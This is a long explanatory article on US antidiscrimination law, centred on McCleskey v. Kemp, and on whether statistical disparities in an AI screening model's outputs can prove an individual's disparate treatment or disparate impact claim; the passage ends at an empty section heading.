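# Can group disparities in an AI system's outputs support one person's discrimination claim against its developer? McCleskey v. Kemp and US law

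## What is the difference between disparate treatment and disparate impact?

US federal law forbids employers, landlords, lenders and public bodies to discriminate on the basis of certain protected traits, such as race, sex, age and disability. Many of these organizations now use AI systems to sort applicants, and the share of applicants who get through can differ sharply between groups. A rejected applicant who wants to sue over such a difference soon encounters *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), in which the US Supreme Court held that a statistical study of racial disparities in death sentences did not prove that one man's sentence was the product of intentional discrimination. How much the ruling matters outside criminal law depends largely on whether the person's legal theory is disparate treatment or disparate impact.

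Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected trait. The plaintiff must prove discriminatory purpose, meaning that the decision-maker acted at least partly because of the decision's effect on a group. Knowing that a decision will fall harder on one group is not enough. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice falls more heavily on a protected group without sufficient justification, and under the usual reading the plaintiff need not prove discriminatory purpose. Many federal antidiscrimination statutes allow both theories, according to the Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress.

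### Griggs v. Duke Power

Duke Power's employment practices included examples of both. Until July 1965, the company employed Black workers at its generating station in Draper, North Carolina, only in the Labor Department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in the four operating departments. This was open disparate treatment, and it ended just as Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal ban on employment discrimination, took effect.

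The company then let Black workers apply to the other departments under certain conditions. A worker who wanted to leave Labor needed a high school diploma. New employees outside Labor needed a diploma and satisfactory scores on two aptitude tests. Existing employees without a diploma could later qualify by passing two tests, one of general intelligence and one of mechanical comprehension. The pass marks were close to the national median for high school graduates, so the tests would have screened out about half of all graduates. The rules did not mention race, but in the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In another case, 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates had passed a set of tests that included the two Duke Power used.

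The lower courts found that the company had no racial purpose in adopting the rules, and the Court of Appeals concluded that it had therefore not broken the law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that conclusion. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote in the opinion, available on FindLaw, that Title VII also covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". An employer could keep a requirement that excluded Black workers only by showing that it related to job performance. Duke Power could not show this. It had adopted the diploma and the tests without meaningful study, on a general belief that they would improve the workforce, and white employees hired before the diploma rule had continued to do satisfactory work and win promotions. The company lost even though Burger accepted that its offer to pay two thirds of the tuition for high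 school training suggested good faith.

Under *Griggs*, employers may use a test on which groups score differently if it measures the person for the job. An AI screening model that predicts job performance may therefore be lawful despite the gap it produces between groups. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII's text in 1991. A court now considers whether a specific practice causes the gap, whether the employer can justify the practice, and whether a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer as well.

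### What the Constitution requires

*Griggs* interpreted a statute. Five years later, two rejected applicants to the Washington, D.C., police force argued that the Constitution imposed the same rule. Recruits had to score at least 40 out of 80 on "Test 21", a verbal ability test that the Civil Service Commission had developed for general use in the federal service. Black applicants failed it at about four times the white rate, and nobody had checked whether scores predicted police performance. The applicants did not claim that anyone meant to exclude them. The Court of Appeals applied *Griggs* and ruled in their favor.

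In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the appeals court's ruling. Justice Byron White wrote for the majority that an official act is not unconstitutional solely because it affects one race more than another. It must also have a discriminatory purpose. This requirement applies to the states under the Fourteenth Amendment's Equal Protection Clause and to the federal government under the Fifth Amendment, which imposes a similar duty. White's main worry was that the opposite rule could put in doubt a whole range of tax, welfare and licensing laws that weigh more heavily on the poor, and so on the average Black person. He thought legislatures should decide whether to extend such a rule beyond the areas where statutes already imposed it.

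Justice White also addressed individual claims, in a passage that bears closely on the rejected job applicant's problem. White candidates who failed Test 21 could not have claimed that it denied them equal protection, and the two Black plaintiffs were in no better position. The fact that other Black candidates had also failed did not, alone, show that the test denied these two men equal protection. The group's results were still evidence, because a court may infer purpose from all the facts, including a disproportionate effect. In some jury cases, the exclusion of Black jurors had been so complete that it was very hard to explain on nonracial grounds. Here, the police department's record weighed against inferring a discriminatory purpose, since the department had actively recruited Black officers and 44% of its recruits since August 1969 were Black.

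The Constitution matters when a government body, such as a police department or state university, uses the AI system. A private company does not violate the Equal Protection Clause by using a biased model, so claims against it come from statutes. Public employers are subject to both the Constitution and Title VII, which Congress extended to government employees in 1972. A job applicant rejected by a city agency could therefore lose a constitutional claim for lack of proof of discriminatory purpose but win a disparate impact claim under Title VII.

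### The main statutes

| Statute | What it covers | Can a private person sue without proving intent? |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 | Employment: race, color, religion, sex, national origin | Yes |
| Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA) | Employment: age, from 40 upward | Yes, on narrower grounds; courts disagree about outside job applicants |
| Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) | Disability, in employment, public services and businesses open to the public | Yes, against criteria that screen out disabled people |
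| Fair Housing Act | Sale, rental and financing of homes: race, color, religion, sex, national origin, disability, family status | Yes, within limits |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Lending: race, sex, age and several other traits | Unsettled |
| Section 1981 | Race, in making and enforcing contracts, including employment contracts | No |
| Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 | Programs that receive federal money: race, color, national origin | No |

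Title VII's text allows disparate-impact claims, although in June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that disparate-impact liability is unconstitutional. The law firm Arnall Golden Gregory points out in *DOJ Concludes Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Is Unconstitutional* (2026) that private claims remain available unless courts rule otherwise. Under the ADEA, impact claims rest on the Supreme Court's 2005 decision in *Smith v. City of Jackson*, which, as the legal advocacy group Public Justice notes, allowed them on a narrower basis than Title VII does.

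Victims of housing discrimination can sue for themselves, as Carpenter (2024) explains in *The Fair Housing Act (FHA)*, but the Supreme Court has urged lower courts to dispose quickly of disparate-impact claims that do not meet its cautionary standards. The federal housing department, HUD (2026), has proposed deleting its disparate-impact regulations and leaving the matter to the courts. That would remove the agency's interpretation of the Act without changing the Act or the Supreme Court's decision.

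Disparate-impact law has changed most in credit. Courts and regulators long accepted impact claims under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the regulations under that Act, then removed every reference to an "effects test" from them, effective July 21, 2026. It is unclear whether courts will adopt the Bureau's interpretation, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). In October, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the change (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026).

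It is settled that private plaintiffs cannot bring disparate impact claims under Section 1981 or Title VI. Section 1981 dates from 1866 and entitles people of every race to make and enforce contracts on the same terms as white citizens. The Supreme Court limited it to purposeful discrimination in *General Building Contractors v. Pennsylvania* (1982). In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Court held that private plaintiffs can sue under Title VI only over intentional discrimination. It left open whether federal agencies may act against unintended effects under their own Title VI regulations, and many agencies adopted rules that allow it. The Department of Justice (2025) removed the prohibition on unintended effects from its rules in December 2025, and HUD proposed doing the same in August 2026.

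### A screening model with a gap

Suppose a software company (the developer) builds a model that scores résumés, and a private employer (the deployer) uses it to decide which applicants a recruiter will see. The model advances 2,000 of the 5,000 white applicants and 1,500 of the 5,000 Black applicants. The selection rate, the share of a group that passes the screen, is 40% for white applicants and 30% for Black applicants. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.75.

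The gap is too large to attribute to chance. If race made no difference to the results, the two rates would typically differ by about one percentage point, but they differ by ten. The ratio is also below 0.80, the level that federal employment regulations generally use to decide whether a difference is substantial, according to the Congressional Research Service. Yet no rule in the model mentions race, and nobody at either company has said or written anything hostile to Black applicants. One of the 3,500 Black applicants the model rejected wants to sue.

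Because the employer is private, this applicant has no constitutional claim against it and must rely on Title VII and Section 1981. A disparate-treatment claim, available under both, requires that someone acted because of race, such as an engineer who built in a penalty or a manager who picked this product for its effect on Black applicants. The applicant knows of no such person. A disparate-impact claim, available only under Title VII, can start from the 0.75 figure and does not require discriminatory intent, though the employer may still defend the model as a sound measure of fitness for the job.

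### How the gap can arise without anyone intending it

The simplest way for an AI system to produce group disparities is to learn them from its training data. Developers commonly train a screening model on past résumés, adjusting it until its scores match each applicant's recorded outcome. If recruiters used to pass over Black applicants, out of prejudice or because they hired friends of existing staff, a model that matches the record well will continue to pass them over. *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI*, from the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, reports that Amazon trained a recruiting tool on ten years of résumés from a mostly male workforce and that the tool marked women's résumés down. The Leadership Conference is a coalition that campaigns for impact liability, so it has an interest in such stories, but the mechanism does not depend on its politics.

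General-purpose language data can have a similar effect. Language software represents words as lists of numbers, called embeddings, which place words close together if they are used in similar contexts. Researchers have found that names common among white Americans are closer to words such as "loyal" and "honest", while names common among Black Americans are closer to words such as "sickness" and "assault". A developer who uses such data can produce a model that responds to the name on a résumé, even if the developer never thought about names.

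A less obvious source of disparity is the choice of what the model predicts. No data set records who would make a good employee, so a developer has to pick something measurable to predict instead. A widely used health care algorithm used past spending to stand in for medical need. Because the health system had spent less on Black patients, the algorithm consistently underestimated how sick they were. In hiring, the stand-in might be supervisors' ratings or length of service. Biased supervisors would distort the ratings, and length of service would count against people who left because those supervisors treated them badly. A model could predict either measure accurately and still misjudge the applicants.

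Deleting race from the data does not remove these effects, because other fields act as proxies that carry much of the same information. ZIP code often indicates race because of residential segregation, and surnames or language preferences can too. A model can put weight on these proxies because they helped it match past results. Leaving out relevant information can do similar harm. Mary Louis, a Black renter with a housing voucher, sued the tenant-screening company SafeRent after her rental application was rejected, alleging that its score failed to count the part of the rent that vouchers pay, about 73%. Black and Hispanic people make up a disproportionate share of voucher holders.

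A model can produce a racial gap even when nobody can find a proxy for race in it. An independent monitor found that the lending model of Upstart, an online loan company, did not use proxies for race but still approved Black applicants at lower rates. Unequal schooling, wealth and work histories can cause such a gap, as unequal schooling did at Duke Power. If the skills that a résumé model measures matter for the job, the gap may be lawful. A model that marks down Black-sounding names would be much harder to defend. Either model could produce the same 40% and 30%, so an applicant cannot tell from those figures which one was used.

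The developer usually holds the information that would show whether a model classified people by race, often as a trade secret, and some models are so complex that even their builders cannot readily explain a score. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights cites this as a practical reason to keep disparate impact claims, because once such a claim is under way, the plaintiff can demand documents and data from the other side. If these reveal that the model did classify people by race, the plaintiff could add a claim of intentional discrimination.

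## What did McCleskey v. Kemp decide, and whom does it bind?

*Washington v. Davis* established that an unequal effect does not violate the Constitution without a discriminatory purpose. In *McCleskey*, the Supreme Court applied that rule to Warren McCleskey, who was facing execution. He had a statistical study of more than 2,000 murder cases, but no evidence that anyone involved in his own trial was prejudiced. The Court held, five to four, that the study was not enough to prove a discriminatory purpose in his case.

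### The crime and the sentence

According to the majority opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), McCleskey, a Black man, and three accomplices robbed a furniture store in Fulton County, Georgia, in 1978. All four carried guns. A white police officer answered a silent alarm and entered the store, and someone fired two shots, one of which hit him in the face and killed him. McCleskey confessed to the robbery but denied shooting the officer. At trial, the state showed that at least one of the bullets came from a revolver matching the description of McCleskey's gun, and two witnesses testified to hearing him admit to the shooting.

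The jury convicted him of murder. Georgia juries could consider a death sentence only after finding at least one aggravating circumstance listed in the state's code, and this jury found two: the killing happened during an armed robbery, and the victim was a police officer on duty. McCleskey offered no mitigating evidence. The jury recommended death, and the judge imposed it. After losing in the state courts, McCleskey asked a federal court to set the sentence aside, arguing that Georgia administered the death penalty in a racially discriminatory way.

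### The Baldus study

His main evidence was the work of three professors, David Baldus, Charles Pulaski and George Woodworth. They had gathered data on Georgia murder cases from the 1970s and recorded 230 nonracial facts that might explain a sentence, such as the defendant's criminal record and role in planning the killing.

Before any adjustment for those facts, 11% of defendants charged with killing a white person were sentenced to death, compared with 1% of those charged with killing a Black person. White defendants seemed to fare worse than Black defendants, with 7% and 4% sentenced to death, respectively. Splitting the cases by the race of both the defendant and the victim explains why the rate was higher for white defendants.

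| Defendant and victim | Received a death sentence | Prosecutor sought a death sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendant, white victim | 22% | 70% |
| White defendant, white victim | 8% | 32% |
| Black defendant, Black victim | 1% | 15% |
| White defendant, Black victim | 3% | 19% |

Among defendants whose victims were white, Black defendants received death sentences nearly three times as often as white defendants. But only 9.2% of Georgia homicides involved a Black defendant and a white victim, while 60.7% involved a Black victim. Killings of Black people rarely led to a death sentence, which lowered the overall rate for Black defendants.

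Raw rates can mislead, because killings of white people might have been worse crimes on average. Baldus therefore used multiple regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. In a model with 39 nonracial variables, having a white victim multiplied the odds of a death sentence by 4.3, and being a Black defendant multiplied them by 1.1. Being the main planner of the killing multiplied them by 2.3, and a previous conviction for a crime such as murder or armed robbery multiplied them by 4.9.

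A larger model that used all 230 variables sorted the cases into eight levels by how aggravated the crime was. Juries imposed no death sentences in the 88 cases at the two lowest levels, and imposed them in 88% of the 58 cases at the highest level. In the 326 cases in between, where jurors and prosecutors had a real choice, 34.4% of white-victim cases ended in a death sentence, compared with 14.4% of Black-victim cases. Baldus testified that McCleskey's case belonged to this middle range.

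### What the figure of 4.3 means

The majority wrote that killers of white victims were "4.3 times as likely" to be sentenced to death, and the dissenters repeated the phrase. Both made the common mistake of treating an odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a 20% chance corresponds to odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25.

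Multiplying the odds by 4.3 raises the chance by different amounts, depending on where it starts. A 1% chance rises to about 4%, close to four times as likely. A 20% chance rises to 52%, or 2.6 times as likely, and a 50% chance rises to 81%, or 1.6 times as likely. In the middle range of the Georgia cases, the death-sentence rate was 2.4 times as high when the victim was white, according to a law review comment on the case that Bendremer, Bramnick and colleagues (1986) published before the Court ruled. The odds ratio for the same two rates is 3.1. The disparity is still not small, but "4.3 times as likely" overstates it for a defendant in McCleskey's position.

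The 4.3 figure is also an average over many cases, adjusted for 39 facts about them. It cannot show whether race affected a particular jury's decision, and it cannot account for things the researchers did not measure, such as how believable a witness was. McCleskey's own expert testified that such models "do not depict the experience of a single individual".

The federal trial judge rejected the study because the data had gaps and the results shifted when the researchers added variables. The judge also concluded that the largest model, with an r² between 0.46 and 0.48, failed to predict the outcome in half of the cases. That misreads r², which measures how much of the variation in outcomes a model accounts for. The Court of Appeals and the Supreme Court both assumed that the study was valid and ruled against McCleskey anyway. But Justice Lewis Powell, who wrote the Supreme Court's majority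 opinion, limited that assumption because he thought even a sophisticated regression could show only a risk that race had entered some sentencing decisions, and a smaller risk that it had entered any particular one.

### The majority's reasons

Powell started from the rule that McCleskey had to prove the decision-makers in his own case acted with discriminatory purpose. McCleskey had offered no evidence specific to his case. Powell reasoned that if the study were enough by itself, it would be enough for every Black defendant in Georgia sentenced to death for killing a white person, whatever the facts.

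The Court had accepted statistics as proof of intent in other cases, when counties kept minorities out of jury pools and when employees sued under Title VII. Powell wrote that the figures in those cases covered fewer entities and that the decisions depended on fewer variables.

The point about entities concerns who made the decisions. One employer or jury commission makes many decisions over time, and they are "fairly attributable to the commission or the employer", so an unexplained gap can indicate "a consistent policy of the decisionmaker". The Baldus figures combined the verdicts of hundreds of juries, each of which decided one case, and Powell thought it far harder to find a policy in them. He had similar doubts about prosecutors, because the voters of each county elect their own district attorney.

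The point about variables concerns what the decision-makers could consider. An employer must judge applicants by their job qualifications, which provide "a common standard by which to assess each employee". The Constitution requires that a jury choosing between life and death be free to consider anything relevant to the defendant's background and character or to the crime. Powell concluded that there was no common standard for comparing defendants sentenced to death with those who were not.

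Powell also thought Georgia had no practical chance to answer the study. An employer accused of discrimination can explain its decisions in court, but jurors cannot testify about why they reached a verdict. He also thought it improper to make prosecutors defend their choices, often years later. In any case, he saw no need for an answer, because the record already contained a legitimate explanation: McCleskey had committed a crime for which Georgia law allowed the death penalty.

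Powell's last reason was that prosecutors and juries need discretion, including the discretion to show mercy. The Court therefore "would demand exceptionally clear proof" before inferring that they had abused it, and it held that the Baldus study did not meet that standard.

McCleskey's second equal protection argument was that the state as a whole had discriminated by keeping its death penalty law despite the disparities. Powell rejected this too. McCleskey would have had to prove that the legislature enacted or kept the law because of its racial effect, not merely in spite of it. McCleskey also pointed to Georgia's openly racial criminal laws from the Civil War era, but Powell gave them little weight as evidence of what officials intended a century later.

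### The Eighth Amendment and the fear of wider claims

The Court had read the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishments to bar death sentences imposed arbitrarily. McCleskey argued that sentences influenced by race were arbitrary. Powell replied that every criminal trial carries some risk of prejudice, and that the question was when the risk became too great for the Constitution to allow. He held that the study did not show "a constitutionally significant risk of racial bias", given Georgia's safeguards, including a separate sentencing hearing and automatic review by the state's highest court.

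Powell also saw "no limiting principle" to claims like McCleskey's. If McCleskey won, prisoners could bring similar claims over other punishments, over disparities involving sex or other minority groups, and even over the defendant's or victim's looks, which some research had linked to sentencing. And he thought legislatures were better placed than courts to weigh statistical studies and decide what to do about them.

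### The dissents

Justice William Brennan thought the death penalty was always unconstitutional, but he argued that McCleskey should win even if it was constitutional. If McCleskey had asked whether the jury was likely to sentence him to death, Brennan wrote, an honest lawyer would have had to tell him that few details of the crime mattered more than the victim's race. Brennan calculated that in the middle range of cases, 20 of every 34 defendants sentenced to death for killing a white person would have been spared if the victim had been Black, so the victim's race more likely than not decided the sentence in a case like McCleskey's.

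Brennan argued that this settled the Eighth Amendment question. The Court had previously struck down death sentences because a state's procedures created a risk of arbitrary results, and it had never required the prisoner to prove that anything improper had happened in his own case. McCleskey was the first to support such a challenge with data on how a system actually worked. Brennan described the majority's concern about further claims as "a fear of too much justice". He thought that few future plaintiffs could match the Baldus study, and that race differs from hair color or looks because the Constitution expressly forbids governments to rely on it.

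Justice Harry Blackmun's dissent dealt with equal protection. His main complaint was that Powell wrote mostly about juries and largely passed over the prosecutor, who decided whether a jury could consider a death sentence. In the cases that reached that decision, prosecutors sought death 70% of the time when the defendant was Black and the victim white, and 15% when both were Black. Lewis Slaton, Fulton County's district attorney for 18 years, testified that his office had no guidelines on when to seek the death penalty. Between 1973 and 1979, the county charged 17 people, including McCleskey, with killing a police officer. Only McCleskey was sentenced to death, and only one of the others, who had killed a Black officer, faced a sentencing hearing. He received a life sentence.

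Blackmun also disputed Powell's comparison with employment, arguing that hiring and promotion involve many factors, some of them irrational, and that decisions often pass through several layers of management. He did not accept that Georgia had been unable to respond, because the state had called an expert who suggested that the killings of white victims were more aggravated on average. The state never tested this idea by comparing equally aggravated cases, but McCleskey's experts did and found that the disparity remained.

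Justice John Paul Stevens thought Georgia could keep its death penalty if the state limited it to the most extreme murders, where the study had found almost no racial effect. He would have sent the case back so that the lower courts could decide whether the study was valid and whether McCleskey's crime fell in the range where race mattered.

Powell later came to agree with the dissenters about the result, and McCleskey would have won if Powell had voted with them. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *35 Years After McCleskey v. Kemp*, Powell named this as the vote he most regretted. His change of mind had no legal effect, and Georgia executed McCleskey in September 1991.

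### Whom the decision binds

The Equal Protection Clause restrains governments, so *McCleskey* applies directly when a public body makes the decision, such as when a court consults a risk score before sentencing or a city uses software to screen job applicants. The clause ordinarily restrains the public body that adopts the software, not the private company that built it. Every state and federal court must follow *McCleskey* when interpreting the federal Constitution, but legislatures can give people more protection by statute, as California did in its Racial Justice Act.

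*Beyond More Accurate Algorithms*, a Michigan Law Review essay about the case and risk-assessment software, concludes, as do many other scholars, that the ruling stands in the way of equal protection challenges to such software, though it acknowledges that the ruling could be argued to cover only death sentences. Some parts of the opinion probably apply more widely than others. The need to prove purpose comes from *Davis*, which was about hiring police officers, and it applies to every government decision. The Court demanded "exceptionally clear proof" because of the role of discretion in criminal justice, so a city's hiring department has much less basis for invoking that standard.

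*McCleskey* does not by itself govern a statutory claim against a private employer or developer. The ruling does not matter in a disparate-impact claim, which does not require proof of discriminatory purpose. In a disparate-treatment claim under Title VII or Section 1981, the defendant can cite *McCleskey* for the point that a group average may not explain one person's result, and the plaintiff can reply that Powell distinguished Title VII cases. The ruling may bear more directly on claims against private organizations that take federal money, such as many universities and hospitals, because the Supreme Court has read Title VI's ban on intentional race discrimination to match the Equal Protection Clause.

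McCleskey limits plaintiffs most where no statute lets them sue without proving intent. A person rejected for a city job can still sue under Title VII, but that law doesn't cover someone who gets a high risk score at a bail or sentencing hearing. Private suits under Title VI require proof of intent, so equal protection may be the main federal argument for the person with the risk score.

### One model in place of hundreds of juries

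Suppose a city, instead of a private employer, uses the résumé model described earlier, which advances 40% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants. A rejected Black applicant sues under the Equal Protection Clause, and the city's lawyers cite *McCleskey*. How many of Powell's reasons would still apply?

His argument about the number of decision-makers is much weaker here because one model, with one set of learned weights, scored all 10,000 applicants. If an employer's decisions over time can reveal a consistent policy, the output of a fixed formula can do so more easily. *Beyond Intent*, a 2021 student Note in the Harvard Law Review, similarly argues that a challenge to one risk-assessment algorithm used in sentencing concerns a single uniform decision-maker and affects only the cases in which that algorithm was used.

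That holds only if the figures come from one decision-maker. If the developer sells the model to 200 cities and each sets its own cutoff score, combining their results would raise the problem Powell saw with Georgia's many district attorneys. The same problem arises if the developer keeps updating the model, or if the software only advises a recruiter who makes the final choice. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a judge's use of a risk score called COMPAS at sentencing, partly because the judge still made the decision. Some models also give different answers to the same input on different runs.

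Powell's point about countless factors also weakens. The model applies the same calculation to every file, and the city can record its inputs, so an expert studying the gap would not have to guess, as Baldus did, which facts the decision-maker saw. The Court of Appeals had objected to the Baldus study because there are "no exact duplicates" among capital defendants. Anyone with access to the model can create duplicates by submitting the same résumé twice with one detail changed. The comparison is less neat for a model that reads whole documents, because it may respond to almost anything in them, but it still applies one rule to all of them.

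The city would also find it hard to claim that it had no chance to explain itself. No rule of jury secrecy protects software. The city chose the product, could have tested it before using it, and can call its engineers as witnesses. Trade secrecy and the complexity of some models remain obstacles, but unlike the bar on questioning jurors, they do not exist to protect the jury system, and a city could avoid both by buying a product it can examine.

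Powell's argument from discretion mostly does not apply to a scoring formula, because he was protecting the freedom of prosecutors and juries to show mercy, which a formula does not have. His worry about endless claims still partly applies. A ruling against one model would not put a whole criminal justice system in doubt, but a model that scores thousands of people will produce gaps along many lines, some by chance. Brennan's answer still seems right to me for race: a court can treat a racial gap as serious without having to do the same for every trait someone might measure.

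The applicant must still prove discriminatory purpose, and that requirement is enough to defeat most claims. Showing that one decision-maker applied one consistent policy distinguishes the case from *McCleskey*, but *Davis* still applies. Test 21, the police exam in *Davis*, was also a single fixed rule that scored every applicant the same way, and its unequal results did not prove a discriminatory purpose. A hidden motive is one natural explanation for a racial gap in a human manager's decisions that qualifications cannot explain, but the formula explains a gap in a model's decisions, and the applicant still has to prove why someone chose that formula.

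The city can easily answer that. As *Beyond More Accurate Algorithms* points out, a government can claim that it adopted the software to reduce racial inequality, and therefore in spite of any racial effect. It can also explain an individual's score by pointing to the traits that the model counts against people. The essay calls this explanation circular, but it closely resembles the one Powell accepted when he pointed to McCleskey's crime. Proof that the model learned from records of past discrimination may not help much either, because Powell gave little weight to old official conduct as evidence of present intent. A gap of 40% to 30% is also far from the "stark" pattern that the Court normally requires for statistics alone to prove discriminatory purpose under the Constitution.

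Scholars have proposed ways around this. *Beyond Intent* would have courts borrow from the jury-pool cases. A defendant would have to show that a risk score produced a racial disparity and that the outcome it predicts, such as future arrest, is open to racial bias. The state would then have to justify the score with more than a general claim of accuracy. Mario Barnes, a law professor, went further in his rewritten *McCleskey* opinion, which would presume purposeful discrimination when a history of official discrimination is combined with a current disparity. Barnes acknowledged that this conflicts with the Court's rule that purposeful discrimination requires a government to have acted because of a racial effect, and neither proposal is current law.

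The applicant would have a much stronger claim if the model used race itself as an input. A government that expressly classifies people by race has to justify doing so, even if no one meant harm, so the applicant would not need statistics to prove a hidden purpose. But the risk-assessment tools used in criminal courts leave race out and rely on facts that correlate with it, such as neighborhood and family criminal history. COMPAS did use gender, and in *Loomis* the Wisconsin court accepted this because it made the predictions more accurate.

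## When have courts let statistics prove intent?

*McCleskey* left in place two groups of Supreme Court decisions, on jury selection and on employment under Title VII, in which a gap between groups was the main evidence of intent. Justice Powell distinguished them from McCleskey's case because their figures described the choices of a single jury commission or employer. The people who relied on those figures also had other evidence, which is a problem for someone who has only a screening model's results.

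### Jury lists in Hidalgo County

After a Texas jury convicted Rodrigo Partida of burglary with intent to rape, he challenged how Hidalgo County had chosen the grand jury that indicted him in 1972. A judge appointed a few local commissioners, who picked 15 to 20 residents for each grand jury list. According to the census, 79.1% of the county's residents were Mexican-American, but only 339 (39%) of the 870 people on the lists over 11 years had Spanish surnames.

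In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court held, five to four, that Partida had proved intentional discrimination. He had shown that Mexican-Americans were a distinct group, that grand jury lists had underrepresented them for years, and that the selection method was open to abuse, since the jury commissioners had wide discretion and could recognize a Spanish surname. This created a presumption of discrimination that Texas had to rebut. Its only witness was the judge who appointed the commissioners, and the commissioners, who could have explained their choices, never testified.

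The state's lawyer suggested that differences in schooling explained the gap. The Court calculated that Mexican-Americans still made up 65% of the county's residents aged 25 and over who had any schooling. It also found no evidence in the record that the commissioners had considered education. The Court gave no weight to an explanation that Texas might have proved but hadn't.

Blackmun wrote the majority opinion in *Castaneda v. Partida* and Powell dissented. They reversed roles in *McCleskey* ten years later. Powell stressed that Mexican-Americans held much of the political power in the county, and three of the five jury commissioners in Partida's case were Mexican-American. Blackmun refused to presume that people never discriminate against members of their own group.

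Jury cases require little connection between the group and the individual. The Constitution forbids a state from indicting a defendant through a grand jury from which it has deliberately excluded his group, so the exclusion itself wronged Partida. The Court did not ask whether a more representative grand jury would have refused to indict him. A rejected job applicant, however, is challenging the rejection itself, so they need a way to connect the pattern to their own case.

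### The two stages of Teamsters

Courts have let statistics help prove intent in pattern-or-practice employment cases, where the plaintiff alleges that intentional discrimination was the defendant's regular way of operating. The leading example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *International Brotherhood of Teamsters v. United States* (1977). The federal government had sued T.I.M.E.-D.C., a nationwide trucking company, over hiring for its long-distance driving jobs, which paid more than its local ones. In March 1971, 9% of the company's employees were Black or had Spanish surnames. Of its 1,828 long-distance drivers, eight were Black and five had Spanish surnames, and the company had hired all eight Black drivers after the litigation began. Just over half of Atlanta's residents were Black, but all 57 of the company's long-distance drivers there were white.

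Government witnesses also described more than 40 specific incidents. When George Taylor, a Black city driver in Los Angeles, asked about long-distance work, a manager told him, "I don't feel that the company is ready for this right now." A personnel officer in Denver told Feliberto Trujillo, a dockworker, that he had a strike against him because he was "a Chicano".

The company argued that statistics could never prove a pattern of discrimination by themselves. Justice Potter Stewart, writing for the Court, replied that the government had not relied on statistics alone, and that statistics were as valid in employment cases as in jury cases. The company also blamed low turnover for its nearly all-white driving force, but it had hired hundreds of long-distance drivers between July 1965 and January 1969, none of them Black.

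Stewart then explained how a court should move from evidence about a group to claims by individuals. In the first stage, the government must prove that discrimination was the employer's "standard operating procedure" rather than a series of isolated acts. It does not need evidence about each person it wants to help. The employer can respond that the figures are inaccurate, that they reflect hiring from before the law applied, or that it made too few decisions to reveal a regular practice. If the response fails, the court can order the employer to stop discriminating.

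At the second stage, the court decides who gets individual relief. Each person has to show only that they applied for the job and did not get it. The court then presumes that the employer's discriminatory policy caused the rejection, and the employer must prove that it had a lawful reason, such as that there was no vacancy or that the applicant was not qualified. The plaintiff can still try to show that this reason is a pretext.

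Stewart gave several reasons for the presumption. Proof of a general policy makes it more likely that any single decision was part of it. The employer has also been shown to have broken the law, and it has the records that would show why it rejected a particular person. For more than 300 workers, the trial judge had found no evidence either way about whether the company had harmed them individually. Under Stewart's rule, any of them who had applied for a long-distance job after Title VII took effect would be entitled to relief unless the company could prove it had a lawful reason for rejecting them. Workers who had never applied had to prove that they would have done so if the company had not discriminated.

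A similar presumption would solve much of the rejected applicant's problem in the résumé example. The employer would have to prove that it had a lawful reason for the rejection, so the applicant would not have to find out what the model did with their résumé. But someone would first have to prove that the employer had a policy of intentional discrimination.

### Hazelwood and the choice of comparison

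Less than a month after *Teamsters*, the Court considered how large a gap has to be. The Hazelwood School District, in the suburbs of St. Louis, hired its first Black teacher in 1969. Its teachers were 1.4% Black in the 1972–73 school year and 1.8% Black the next. The federal government alleged a pattern of discrimination. Besides the statistics, it pointed to evidence of past discrimination, to 55 Black applicants the district had rejected, and to a loose hiring process in which principals chose the "most competent" person partly by personality, appearance and poise. The trial judge ruled for the district, partly because only about 2% of its pupils were Black.

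In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the racial makeup of the district's teachers should be compared with that of qualified teachers in the area where it hired, not with that of its pupils. Stewart, again writing for the majority, wrote that when disparities are gross, "they alone may in a proper case constitute prima facie proof" of a pattern or practice of discrimination. Prima facie proof is evidence strong enough to win if the other side doesn't answer it.

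But the government did not win, because the size of the gap depended on which teachers the Court counted. St. Louis was trying to keep its teaching staff 50% Black, and Hazelwood argued that this distorted the figures for the area. In the two years after Title VII began to cover public employers, Hazelwood hired 405 teachers, 15 of them Black.

| Comparison area | Black share of teachers | Expected Black hires | Actual Black hires | Difference |
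|---|---|---|---|---|
| St. Louis city and county | 15.4% | 62 | 15 | More than 6 standard deviations |
| County only | 5.7% | 23 | 15 | Less than 2 standard deviations |

A standard deviation measures how far a result typically strays from the expected number by chance. The Court had explained the calculation in *Castaneda*. If the commissioners had drawn 870 names at random from a population that was 79.1% Mexican-American, they would have drawn about 688 Mexican-Americans. The standard deviation is the square root of 870 × 0.791 × 0.209, or about 12. The actual number was 339, about 29 standard deviations below the expected number. The Court's rule of thumb is that a difference of more than two or three standard deviations makes chance a doubtful explanation.

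The justices sent *Hazelwood* back for the trial judge to choose the comparison area. Justice Stevens dissented. He argued that the city belonged in the comparison because a third of the teachers the district hired had been living there, and that the district had already had its chance to answer the government's evidence.

### The test applied to a screening model

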